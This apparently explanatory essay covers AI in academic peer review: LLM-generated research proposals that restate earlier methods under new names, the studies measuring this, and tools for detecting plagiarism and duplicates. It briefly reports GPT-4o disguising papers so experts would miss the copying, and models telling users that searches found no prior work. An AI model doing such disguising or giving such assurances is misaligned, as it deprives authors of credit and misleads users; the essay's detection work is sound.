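Few reviewers give numbers. In *We Need to Desk Reject More and Faster*, Haritz Puerto reports that of the 12 submissions he reviewed for his last three conferences and workshops, four had clearly invented references or broke the submission guidelines. He calls this anecdotal, though friends told him of similar experiences. Even if the 12 were a random sample, four would be compatible with a true share of about 14% to 61%.

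The count also combines two faults that may have different causes. An invented reference is a fairly good sign that someone used a language model carelessly. ACL's chairs found invented references in over 100 papers they had already accepted, so papers that pass review can also have this fault. The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

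Breaches of the guidelines often have nothing to do with AI. In *Please follow the rules for ARR ACL papers*, Reiter (2026) complains of unreadable figures and of literature reviews pushed into appendices. He blames research culture, because authors see these habits in published papers and newcomers copy them.

Puerto also says that he told the organisers of an ACL reviewing cycle that two papers should be desk-rejected, and had no answer five days later. He could have taken one of the other papers still waiting for reviewers. Delays like this probably explain some of the anger in reviewers' accounts.

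Reviewers who post about their reviewing are also not typical, because someone who receives four ordinary papers has little reason to post. If only 5% of submissions were worthless and a conference assigned four papers at random to each reviewer, about 1.4% of reviewers would get two or more worthless papers. At a conference with 18,000 reviewers, about 250 people could then truthfully report that at least half of their batch was worthless.

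Balzer's thread also includes less dramatic experiences, which usually go unreported. Aldrich (2026), another programming-languages researcher, replied that he had not yet come across an AI-generated paper, though he had heard they were very common in other subfields. Milano, who was serving on three of the four selection committees of a leading publication in the field that year, did not feel overwhelmed by AI-generated papers.

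Reviewers can also mistake honest work for machine output. msukhareva has seen researchers who barely speak English win best-paper awards at top conferences, and notes that such researchers' papers can look AI-generated if they used a model to correct the language. Arditi and colleagues think writing help is especially useful to these researchers. A complaint that a paper merely sounds like AI therefore deserves little weight. Balzer's complaint is stronger because it concerns parts that do not fit together, which language correction would not explain.

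ACL Rolling Review's organisers see far more papers than any reviewer, and in June 2026 they gave a much milder account. Submissions had risen from 10,518 in the January cycle to 17,087 in May, while the number of qualified reviewers had risen only from 8,633 to 10,636. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), the editors and program chairs called this a "luxury problem". They wrote that there were too many "good-faith, properly formatted research papers" because the community had become too productive. The letter was an apology to authors who had just received extra reviewing work, which may have encouraged a generous tone.

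ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (September 2026) mentions "cases of outright spam" but does not give a number for them. It also reports that 38% of the May submissions, or about 6,500 papers, came from authors with no available publication record. Most of these authors submitted only one paper, so people like the serial workshop submitter cannot make up much of the group. Many are probably more like Milano's undergraduates, or are newcomers with sound work.

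## How does a language model come to plagiarise a paper?

A language model can come to plagiarise a paper in two ways. In *deliberate rewriting*, a person gives the model a published paper to reword for submission. In *unwitting restatement*, a person asks the model for a new idea and gets an old method under new names, which the person believes is new. An author who can't explain a paper may therefore also not know whose method it contains. Deliberate rewriting is misconduct, but a well-meaning student could restate an old method unwittingly.

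In *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, published in Times Higher Education, a journal editor describes what looks like deliberate rewriting. Over several months the editor handled more than 20 manuscripts that seemed to present new research but turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their structure, methods, figures and tables closely followed the originals, but the wording overlapped abnormally little. The matching tables are the strongest evidence that somebody gave the model the original paper, since a model asked only for an idea would be very unlikely to produce another study's results.

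The technique is the same as for the paraphrased duplicates at AAAI, except that the original is someone else's paper. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) imagines a person going further and telling a model to survey a conference's latest papers and combine their results into a new submission. This would be harder to trace because the submission would have no single source.

### Why a model restates work without naming it

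A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, which includes many research papers. Each passage slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The trained weights combine the effects of all those texts without recording which paper contributed what. Mossel points out that current models keep no record linking a passage of their output to its source documents, and generally can't reconstruct one.

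When someone asks for a new way to solve a problem, the model writes a description that fits the request. Published solutions to that problem fit well, so the model may reproduce one. Asking for novelty probably changes the method's name more reliably than the method itself, because a new name is easy to produce and the model has no list of the papers it was trained on to check the method against.

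Giving the model a search tool only partly solves this. The model might retrieve ten papers, cite all ten, and still take its method from an eleventh in its training data. A careful user might then ask whether the idea already exists. Mossel describes models answering that they searched and could not find the result, which leads the user to declare it new. That answer can be accurate, since a search for a name the model has just invented will find nothing.

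This explains how restatement can happen unintentionally, but not how often it does. Researchers have extracted word-for-word training text from language models. Mossel predicts, without measuring it, that models also reproduce ideas from their training data and that this affects much of the recent literature. Even if so, some of what a model proposes could still be new.

### A generator with a weak novelty check

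The best measurement so far concerns a system that produces research proposals. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built it around Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare AI ideas with human ones. It works in six steps:

1. **Retrieve papers.** The model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and collects up to 120 papers on a topic. It then scores them for relevance, for whether they report experiments, and for how likely they are to inspire new projects.
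2. **Generate ideas.** The model writes 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt includes six example ideas and the titles and abstracts of ten of the best retrieved papers. It also lists the titles of earlier ideas, so that the model avoids repeating itself.
3. **Remove duplicates.** Software turns each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards ideas that are too close to one another. About 5% survive, or 200 of the 4,000.
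4. **Expand.** The model turns each surviving idea into a full proposal with a problem, a motivation, a method and an experiment plan.
5. **Rank.** The model compares proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the better one in each pair gains a point.
6. **Check novelty.** The model compares each proposal with existing papers and rejects those that match. This removed only about 1% of proposals.

Only the last step looks for copies of published work. Removing duplicates only stops the model from repeating itself. Si and colleagues chose their ranker because it picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs of accepted and rejected ICLR submissions, so it would presumably rank a reworded version of a successful paper highly.

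In blind reviews by 79 researchers, the resulting AI proposals scored significantly higher for novelty than ideas written by 49 human experts. But the reviewers were judging whether an idea seemed new to them, and they had no particular reason to suspect that an unfamiliar term might refer to a familiar method.

### What happened when experts looked for the sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave experts a different task, which was to presume that a document was plagiarised and look for the source. Their study covered 50 documents:

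- 36 new proposals, which they produced with Si and colleagues' generator on 12 topics
- 4 example proposals that Si and colleagues had published
- 10 papers by the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that runs experiments and writes complete papers.

The generator had explicit instructions not to copy or build on the papers it retrieved, so any copying was not at the user's request.

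Thirteen experts took part. Twelve of them each rated three of the new proposals, choosing from five the ones closest to their expertise. They often spent more than an hour on one proposal. At a conference, this would add to the two to five hours an ordinary review takes. The thirteenth expert, Gupta, rated the 14 published documents together with one of the other twelve.

The experts scored each document from 1 to 5:

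| Score | How the document's method relates to earlier work |
|---|---|
| 5 | Matches the method of one or two earlier papers point for point |
| 4 | Combines substantial parts of two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | Resembles earlier papers, without an exact match |
| 2 | Resembles earlier papers only slightly |
| 1 | Is completely new |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They then asked the suspected source papers' authors to check the comparison, and adjusted the scores to match those authors' judgements. After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still counted as plagiarised. Including claims that the source authors had not verified, the number was 18 (36%).

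Gupta and Pruthi report that another 32% of the documents partially overlapped with earlier work. Experts rated only two documents as completely new. None of the plagiarised documents credited its source. In a separate test, automated plagiarism detectors did badly at detecting copied ideas.

### One method under two names

Gupta and Pruthi's main example is *Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*, one of Si and colleagues' published proposals. The proposal is a method for estimating how confident a language model is in an answer. Its source is *Generating with Confidence* (2023), which addresses the same problem.

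The source method relies on the fact that a model that knows an answer tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing gives different answers. It asks the same question several times and measures how similar each pair of answers is. The similarities go into a table called a weighted adjacency matrix. Suppose that a model answers a question three times, and that the first two answers nearly agree while the third differs:

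$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry in row 1, column 2 is the similarity between answers 1 and 2, and each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. A simple measure of uncertainty is one minus the average entry. For *m* answers with similarities *w<sub>ij</sub>*,

$$U = 1-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}.$$

Here the average is 5.2/9, or about 0.58, so the uncertainty is 0.42. If all three answers had agreed at 0.9, the uncertainty would have been 0.07.

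The AI-generated proposal follows the same steps:

| *Generating with Confidence* | *Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification* |
|---|---|
| Collect several answers to one question | Collect several lines of reasoning about one question |
| Measure how similar each pair of answers is | Measure how well each pair of lines of reasoning agrees |
| Record the similarities in a weighted adjacency matrix | Record the agreement in a "resonance graph" |
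| Calculate uncertainty from the matrix | Calculate confidence from the graph |

The disguise is in the third row. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a weighted adjacency matrix is the standard way to record how strong each line is. A "resonance graph" is therefore the same object under a name nobody had used before. The switch from answers to lines of reasoning leaves the rest of the method unchanged, though someone could defend it as a small variation.

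Expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had given this proposal an average overall score of 6 out of 10, the third highest among the eight randomly chosen human and AI proposals that the study printed in full. A reviewer would have needed to know the 2023 paper to notice the overlap, or to ignore the new vocabulary and search for what the method does.

The problem was not limited to one system. Gupta and Pruthi also trace DualDiff, a paper by the AI Scientist, to an earlier method.

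### How reliable is the 24%?

The instruction to presume plagiarism could have led experts to see it where there was none. In replies to their peer reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to looking for bugs in a program, where someone who expects bugs finds more of them and others can then confirm that they are real. The comparison works well for finding a source paper, but less well for deciding how much similarity is too much, since the line between a 3 and a 4 on their scale is a matter of judgement.

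The source papers' authors lowered the experts' score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. We might expect people to exaggerate how much of their work was copied, so these reductions make the 12 remaining cases more credible. The reductions also show that the experts' first scores were often too high, which is a good reason to prefer 24% to the unverified 36%.

Another problem is that the 50 documents include some that prompted the study. Gupta had already read ten of the published documents during exploratory work and found substantial overlap in six. Five of the 14 published documents were verified as plagiarism, compared with 7 of the 36 new proposals, or 19%. The 19% is a fairer estimate for the generator, although with so few proposals the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The experts' choice of proposals could also have raised the figure,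 if they tended to pick ones that reminded them of papers they knew.

The rate may also be too low, because only one expert rated each new proposal and could easily have missed a source. Gupta and Pruthi therefore call 24% a lower bound. But some of the matches could be too generous, in which case the true rate could be lower than 24%. It seems safer to say that about a fifth of this generator's proposals restated earlier methods closely enough to convince both an expert and the source's author.

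The most serious gap is that the experts rated no human-written proposals, so nobody can tell how much of the overlap is specific to AI. When a reviewer objected, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model search for complaints of plagiarism in the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The reviews contained serious complaints about 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference.

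That comparison is weak because those reviewers were not looking for plagiarism. Ordinary reviewers also missed the plagiarism in *Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*. The low rates for human papers could reflect less copying, less searching, or both.

Gupta and Pruthi could have used a much better control. Si and colleagues had collected 49 proposals from human experts, in the same template and writing style as the AI ones. Gupta and Pruthi could have mixed some of these in without telling the experts judging them which were which. The human rate would probably not have been zero, since Si and colleagues' reviewers complained that some human ideas were small changes to known techniques.

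The reviewers of Gupta and Pruthi's paper disagreed about how much these weaknesses mattered. One wanted substantial revisions and a resubmission, while another thought the paper was close to award standard. ACL published it in 2025 and gave it an Outstanding Paper award. The study shows convincingly that unwitting restatement happens and that expert reviewers can miss it, but it is much weaker evidence that models restate earlier work more often than people do.

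### Do newer models still do it?

The documents come from systems built in 2024, and one generator produced 40 of the 50. Later studies cover other systems or other questions, so none settles whether the rate has changed.

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas from their own generator in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They had 43 researchers spend an average of about 100 hours each carrying out randomly assigned human or AI ideas. Blind reviewers then scored the finished projects. The average novelty score of the AI ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73 out of 10, while the human ideas' average stayed at about 4.9.

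The AI ideas therefore lost their apparent advantage in novelty once people carried them out. Hidden overlap with earlier papers could be one reason, because reviewers may recognise a method more easily from its code and results than from a proposal. But the AI ideas' scores for effectiveness fell even further, from 6.00 to 4.13, so reviewers may just have been disappointed by the results.

*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) tests whether more elaborate systems avoid the problem. Some break a question into parts, and others have several models criticise one another. Six experts rated one proposal from each of five systems. Proposals made with Google's Co-Scientist design and with Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.17 for a system that only criticised and revised its own drafts.

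Saraogi and colleagues take this as evidence that such systems plagiarise less, though they acknowledge that they did not repeat the plagiarism test. Five proposals is a very small sample. More importantly, the experts rated how original a proposal seemed, and a well-disguised copy can seem original.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, and compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from July 2026, restated earlier approaches far less often than the human papers did.

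Gupta and Pruthi lacked this kind of human comparison, and it gives real reason to doubt that current models copy more than people. However, a language model judged the matches. The benchmark's main comparisons find related papers through their titles and abstracts, and if this one did too, it could have missed methods with new names. Human authors also often build openly on a known approach and cite it, which counts as restating but not as plagiarism. Zhong and colleagues caution that the result does not mean the AI proposals are more original.

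### Plagiarism or a failed literature search?

The AI Scientist's developers rejected the charge of plagiarism when *Nature* covered the dispute in August 2025. They argued that many of the uncited overlaps were the kind of omission human authors commonly make. Byeongjun Park, a researcher who found that an AI-generated manuscript closely resembled his own method, did not think the resemblance was strong enough to call plagiarism.

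On this view, the fault is a poor literature search. Researchers often miss earlier papers and reinvent known methods, and the usual remedy is to add a citation and claim less. Calling that plagiarism accuses them of theft when they may never have seen the source.

Mossel takes the opposite view and calls the result "automated plagiarism". An author's work reappears without the author's name because of how the model generates text, whatever the user intended. The idea that plagiarism can be accidental is older than language models.

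One of Gupta and Pruthi's peer reviewers wrote that it is acceptable for people to forget, overlook or reinvent earlier work, but not to take other people's ideas without credit. The disagreement is over which of these a model is doing. Copying took place if the model learned the method from the source, even though the user knew nothing about it, but not if the model arrived at the method independently.

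In the case of the "resonance graph", copying is plausible but unproven. *Generating with Confidence* appeared in May 2023, and the generator used a version of Claude from June 2024, so the paper could well have been in its training data. But outsiders can't search that data, and measuring agreement between answers is a natural idea that a model might reach from general knowledge.

Zhong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how often such coincidences happen. Two of their models finished training before 2026, so they can't have seen the papers used for comparison, yet some of the models' proposals matched those papers. Matches were far more common on the problem and motivation than on the concrete approach. Models evidently do reinvent ideas independently, but this is a less plausible explanation when a whole method matches point for point.

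It makes sense for a conference to judge the paper separately from the person who submitted it. The original authors lose credit whether or not anyone meant to take it, so the paper needs correcting or rejecting. A submitter who searched thoroughly and missed a source has made an ordinary mistake. Someone who submitted a model's idea without looking for earlier versions has been careless with other people's work, even if they didn't mean to copy it.

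Mossel advises researchers to look for close variants of a result before claiming it as their own. The search is useful only if its terms describe what the method does. In the earlier example of the shrunken language model, searching for "activation constancy" would find nothing, but searching for ways to delete the components whose output varies least could lead to the 2023 paper.

Si and colleagues also want researchers to disclose which models and sources they used and how much people contributed. A saved conversation with the model would be especially useful in a dispute, because it could show whether the submitter asked for a new idea or pasted in somebody else's paper.

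## Can rewritten plagiarism be detected?

Software can catch some rewritten plagiarism, but it has to find the source among millions of papers and recognise the same method in different words. Traditional plagiarism checkers look for shared wording, which a language model easily removes. AI-text detectors estimate whether a model wrote the text, which doesn't show whether the method was copied.

### Why text matching fails

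A text matcher cuts each document into short overlapping strings of words and counts the strings that two documents share. Suppose the 2023 paper on shrinking a language model contains the sentence "We delete the components whose output varies least across a thousand sentences." A model rewrites it as "We prune the units whose activations change least across a thousand sentences." Each sentence has 12 words and therefore eight overlapping five-word strings:

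| Original (A) | Paraphrase (B) |
|---|---|
| we delete the components whose | we prune the units whose |
| delete the components whose output | prune the units whose activations |
| the components whose output varies | the units whose activations change |
| components whose output varies least | units whose activations change least |
| whose output varies least across | whose activations change least across |
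| output varies least across a | activations change least across a |
| varies least across a thousand | change least across a thousand |
| **least across a thousand sentences** | **least across a thousand sentences** |

Only the last string appears in both columns, and there are 15 different strings in total. The shared fraction is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{1}{15}\approx 0.07.$$

If the copier had only changed "delete" to "remove", six of ten strings would match and the score would be 0.6. If the paraphrase said "1,000 sentences" instead of "a thousand sentences", the score would be zero, even though the meaning is the same in every version. Lowering the threshold for suspicion wouldn't help much, because unrelated papers also share a few strings, such as "to the best of our knowledge".

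Conference rules cover this kind of copying even though text matching misses it. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) counts rephrasing someone's work with an automated tool, without credit, as plagiarism. But the policy's only numerical limit, a 10% overlap with other work, applies to text, so a thoroughly paraphrased paper can stay under it.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* describes a contest at PAN, a long-running series of text-analysis competitions. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) used language models to paraphrase paragraphs from one scientific article and put them into another on a similar subject. Programs received both articles and had to find the copied passages. A word-matching program from 2012 found only 5% to 8% of the copied text, depending on whether longer passages counted for more. The same program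 found 24% to 35% on the contest's 2012 data.

### Find the source, then compare the methods

The alternative is to compare what the papers mean. This requires retrieving candidate sources from a large collection, then judging whether a candidate's method matches the suspicious paper's.

Retrieval can use keywords. BM25, a standard formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 100,000 articles, a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, while a word found in only ten has about 9.2. Two papers that mention the same obscure dataset will therefore match strongly even if most of their wording differs.

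Retrieval can also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. An embedding model gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so "output varies least" and "most constant activations" should get similar lists. But papers on the same topic also get similar lists, even if their methods have nothing in common. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, tried to fix this by training a small search model on summaries of papers' main ideas. The model found related ideas better than the alternatives on their two test collections, in marketing and language processing.

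In the comparison step, a person or a language model reads both papers and checks whether their methods correspond part by part, as in the earlier table on the "resonance graph". A tool has to succeed at both steps, so its overall detection rate is a product:

$$P(\text{detected}) = P(\text{source retrieved})\times P(\text{match recognised}\mid\text{source retrieved}).$$

If a tool retrieves 60% of sources and recognises 90% of the matches among them, it will detect 54% of cases. Even if it recognised every match, it would detect only 60%.

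### Gupta and Pruthi's test

Gupta and Pruthi, whose study found plagiarism in 24% of AI-generated research documents, also tested whether software could have caught it. They chose 480 papers, 40 on each of 12 topics. GPT-4o turned each paper's title and abstract into a research proposal, with instructions to disguise the source so well that an expert comparing the two would not recognise the copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused to write such proposals.

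Gupta and Pruthi then tested both models as detectors under three conditions. In the first, the model received the proposal and its source. In the second, it could rely only on its training. In the third, it searched Semantic Scholar for up to five rounds, collected up to 50 papers and compared the closest ones with the proposal.

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
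| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

They also tried two other tools on 36 of the proposals, three per topic. Neither OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers, nor Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected any of them. With so small a sample, either tool's true detection rate could be as high as about 10%, which would still be very poor.

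If the models judged retrieved papers as well as they judged the ones they were handed, the two-step formula implies that Claude's search found the source about 58% of the time (51.3/88.8) and GPT-4o's about 77% (68.5/89.0). Most of the failures therefore came from not finding the source. GPT-4o probably had the better memory score because it had written the proposals itself.

In one case that the search caught, GPT-4o had disguised *LongRecipe*, a paper on training language models to handle longer texts, as a proposal called "Contextual Horizons". It renamed "impactful token analysis" as "dynamic sequence simulation" and "position index transformation" as "adaptive positional encoding". But it kept the original's numbers: an increase from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), an 85% reduction in computing resources, and one day of training on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Claude cited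 these numbers when it concluded that the proposal was plagiarised.

Real cases are likely to be harder to detect. GPT-4o was given the source's abstract and copied from that paper alone. A model that accidentally restates a method from its training data may mix several sources and is much less likely to reproduce their exact figures. An earlier Semantic Scholar search on the same topics had also returned the 480 sources, so the detectors were looking for papers that the search engine could find.

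The test was harder than normal use in one respect, because Si and colleagues' original system allows twice as many rounds and papers. But the tools did no better on real cases. When Gupta and Pruthi tried OpenScholar on the documents with verified plagiarism, it listed the true source for only one, and Turnitin found none.

### Has search improved?

The 2026 PAN contest tested the search step on its own. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, used four language models to merge two to four real articles into each new paper. In the main test, programs had to find the sources of 200 such papers among 100,000 articles.

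| Search method | Sources among the top 10 results | Sources among the top 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Keywords (BM25) | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Best entry, which combined both | 85.4% | 96.3% |

The winning team searched for each sentence of the suspicious paper separately, which worked better than searching for longer passages. Keyword searches did surprisingly well because technical terms often survive heavy paraphrasing. This helps catch deliberate rewriting, but it may help less when a paper restates a method under a new name, because the most useful search term may have changed.

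The results also somewhat overstate how well programs can find the sources, because the organisers had language models select papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources, and dropped vague ones. On a second set of 543 papers, made from a single prompt without that selection, the best program they could test put about 80% of the sources in its top ten. They could not test the winning team's program because the team had not submitted its code. The organisers doubt whether some papers in the second set kept enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

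A real search also has to sort through far more papers that aren't the source. OpenScholar's collection is 450 times as large as the contest's. Even so, the best entry shows that search can be much better than it was with Gupta and Pruthi's models, at least when the copier works directly from the source papers.

### False alarms

Every proposal in Gupta and Pruthi's test was plagiarised, so a tool that flagged everything as plagiarism would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag an honest author's work, which a conference needs to know.

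In the 2025 PAN contest, the best program, which used embeddings, found about 82% of the paraphrased text, but only about half of what it flagged was copied. Some papers in the contest also contained paragraphs that a language model had reworded without taking anything from another article. A program built on Meta's Llama model flagged those paragraphs about twice as often as it flagged real plagiarism. A conference that used it could end up accusing authors who had only used a model to tidy their English.

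Newer tools compare a paper's individual contributions with earlier work. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that extracts the contributions a paper claims, searches for related papers and supports each judgement with evidence from real papers. ClaimNov, a similar tool, extracts up to four claims from a proposal and finds the closest earlier claims of the same type (for example, method or result). One model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and a stronger model uses these ratings to decide whether the proposal as a whole is new.

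In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ClaimNov, a check they developed, with seven existing ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise each of 95 ICML 2026 papers in four ways. The mildest disguise changed only the voice, while the most thorough rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. They aimed for versions that shared at most 2% of their six-word strings with the source.

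Each check compared each of the resulting 380 proposals with a pool of up to 20 papers, once with the proposal's source in the pool and once without it. A good check should reject a proposal only when its source is in the pool. It should also pass a separate set of 400 AI-generated ideas that had no match in their pools and that researchers later partly carried out.

| Check | Copies rejected, source in pool | Copies rejected, source removed | New ideas rejected |
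|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 99.7% | 10% | 11.5% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| AutoResearchClaw (word matching) | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |

Si and colleagues' check rejected almost everything in this test, but only about 1% of proposals in their own system. The test used a newer model as judge and supplied a pool of closely related papers, whereas the original check had to search Semantic Scholar. The large difference in rejection rates suggests that the check's results depend heavily on the setup, so neither a pass nor a rejection means much.

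ClaimNov did well, and so did CoI-Agent, a check from an older system for generating ideas. The difference between them is within the margin of error. But the source was always one of at most 20 papers, so the test provides little evidence about search. If a search found the source 77% of the time, as GPT-4o's apparently did, ClaimNov would catch about 74% of copies instead of 97%.

Even a low false positive rate matters when few papers are plagiarised. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions restate someone else's method. At a 74% detection rate, the tool would catch 37 of them. It would also wrongly flag 14 other papers at the 1.5% rate for new ideas, or 45 at the 5% rate for copies without their source. At the higher rate, more than half of the flagged papers would be flagged wrongly, so somebody has to read both the flagged paper and its suspected source before a conference acts.

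Figures can also reveal rewritten plagiarism, as they did in some of the manuscripts that a journal editor described in Times Higher Education. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (2026) provides a test collection for software that detects copied figures. Its developers warn against using such software to accuse people automatically, partly because legitimate figures can look alike.

Organisers are better placed than reviewers to run these tools. ACL forbids reviewers from uploading submissions to AI tools that do not protect confidentiality, but organisers can arrange a private service for the whole conference. The main expense is still human checking, as the computing for ClaimNov's final judgement costs about one cent per proposal.

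### Paraphrased duplicates at one conference

Paraphrased duplicates avoid the problem of searching the whole literature, because the conference already has every version. But the number of possible pairs is enormous. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 submissions, which form

$$\frac{19{,}525\times 19{,}524}{2}\approx 190.6\text{ million pairs}.$$

Comparing every pair at one minute each would take about 1,600 working years. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of papers. The 42,632 papers counted for ICLR 2027 form about 909 million pairs, nearly five times as many. Organisers therefore have to filter out most pairs before a person or language model reads the full papers.

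AAAI-26 did this for the 22,423 papers it had under review, which form about 251 million pairs. (Wagstaff and colleagues give a figure of 502 million, which counts each pair twice.) The organisers narrowed them down in four steps:

1. **Compare abstracts.** OpenReview's software used embeddings to score the similarity of titles and abstracts, and kept each paper's 400 closest matches.
2. **Look for a shared author.** This left 17,170 pairs.
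3. **Compare full texts.** GPT-5 read both papers in each pair and scored their overlap from 0 to 5. It gave 257 pairs a 4 and 41 pairs a 5.
4. **Ask three people.** Three organisers read the most suspicious pairs that were still under review, as AAAI's rules required.

The organisers confirmed 12 of the 21 top-scoring pairs they reviewed, or 57%. In a similar search for papers also sent to other conferences and journals, they confirmed 39 of 49, or 80%. These rates are high enough to decide what to read first, but not to reject papers automatically. GPT-5 also missed cases, since the organisers rejected some papers from pairs it had scored only 2. It was instructed to judge whether the authors were maliciously gaming the system, which is hard to tell from two texts and might have biased the scores.

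The search for shared authors also misses copies submitted under other names. The organisers had GPT-5 compare 18,250 pairs of very similar papers with no author in common, and it gave four pairs a score of 5. People reviewed three of these pairs, and all three led to rejections.

AAAI rejected 141 papers for dual submission. About a third were exact copies of papers also under review at NeurIPS, which ordinary text matching can catch, so not all 141 were paraphrased. Within AAAI, 545 papers, or 2.4% of those under review, were in pairs that GPT-5 scored 4 or 5. The organisers suspect thousands of violations across all the venues they checked.

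Much less is known about paraphrased duplicates at ICLR. In November 2025, its chairs promised "severe consequences" for them, but ICLR was still deciding what these would be and said it would explain them in a later post. Its March 2026 retrospective does not count duplicates separately or state a penalty for them. The best evidence comes from AAAI, which reviewed 26 pairs of AAAI and ICLR submissions and rejected 18 of the AAAI papers as a result. These cases show that some authors sent overlapping work to both conferences, but not how many sent several versions to ICLR.

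ICLR says it will remove duplicate abstracts for its 2027 conference. That should catch careless copies, but an author who has a model rewrite the whole paper can have it rewrite the abstract too.

ICML 2026 set a clearer rule. Agarwal and colleagues require an author's submissions on related topics to cite and discuss one another, and authors must supply anonymous copies of the papers they cite. A violation can lead to the rejection of every paper by any of the authors, including senior co-authors who knew nothing about it. This is harsh on them, but the rule is easier to enforce than a ban on similar papers because organisers only need to establish that two papers are related and that the authors did not mention one in the other.

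AAAI's experience shows why authors need to know the penalty in advance. The organisers warned authors whose papers were in suspicious pairs and encouraged them to withdraw papers that were too similar. Many assumed that withdrawing one version would save the other, but AAAI rejected the remaining version if it confirmed the violation, and some authors protested. It also had to reject a handful of papers it had already accepted.

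### From a reviewer's suspicion to a retraction

When a paper copies someone else's work, detection may depend on a reviewer who happens to know that work. An older case, which involved copied code and had no reported connection to AI, shows what can happen next. Retraction Watch's *Caught by a reviewer* (2024) describes a paper at COLING 2022, a computational linguistics conference, in which five authors from the University of Bologna presented software for evaluating machine-written text. Much of the software came from *jury*, a program by the engineer Devrim Çavuşoğlu and his colleagues at the Turkish company OBSS.

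| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Çavuşoğlu's team releases *jury* under a licence that requires credit |
| October 2022 | The Bologna paper appears |
| May 2023 | A reviewer of the *jury* team's own paper notices the resemblance |
| August 2023 | Çavuşoğlu complains to the COLING committee and ACL |
| October 2023 | A committee member replies that the committee is looking into it |
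| December 2023 | The Bologna software's files now acknowledge *jury* |
| April 2024 | The committee member confirms that the case is plagiarism |
| May 2024 | A retraction notice appears with the code |

The reviewer noticed the resemblance while reading the original team's paper, which was submitted after the copy had appeared. Çavuşoğlu had publicly released his code in 2021, which showed that his work came first. Someone who compared only the papers' dates could have concluded that he was the plagiarist. A researcher whose unpublished method turns up in an AI-generated paper would need similar proof, such as a dated preprint or code repository.

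Çavuşoğlu's complaint listed nine suspected instances of copying, including identical stretches of code and others with slight changes. He argued that the copying was deliberate, because the Bologna authors had mentioned *jury* in their paper and compared its features with their own. The committee member replied that required references to *jury* were missing and that this constituted plagiarism, but did not address intent. The Bologna authors did not respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment.

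That verdict took about eight months and several reminders, and the notice appeared a month later. The committee member said the publication chairs had asked for the retraction "quite a long while ago", so part of the delay came after the decision. One case can't show how long complaints usually take, and ACL's current ethics policy, which obliges reviewers and editors to report signs of plagiarism, dates only from June 2024.

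Plagiarism of a restated method would probably be harder to prove, because there may be no identical code or text to compare. The most convincing evidence would be a comparison like the one for the "resonance graph", which matches each step of the method to its source, ideally with confirmation from the source's authors. Experts need time to prepare such a comparison, and a conference decides on papers in about three months. Unless a reviewer spots the source early, the paper could easily be published before anyone has settled the complaint.

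## Can software tell that a paper was written by AI?

A conference can easily run an AI-text detector on every paper it receives, because the detector needs only the submission. A program that looks for copied methods also has to find the paper each method came from. The best AI-text detectors almost never flag prose that people wrote before language models existed, and they catch most text that a model wrote from scratch. They are much less reliable on prose that a person wrote and a model then polished, which is probably how many honest researchers now work. NeurIPS nevertheless relied on a detector in 2026 when it rejected nearly a fifth of the submissions to one of its tracks.

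### How Pangram scores a paper

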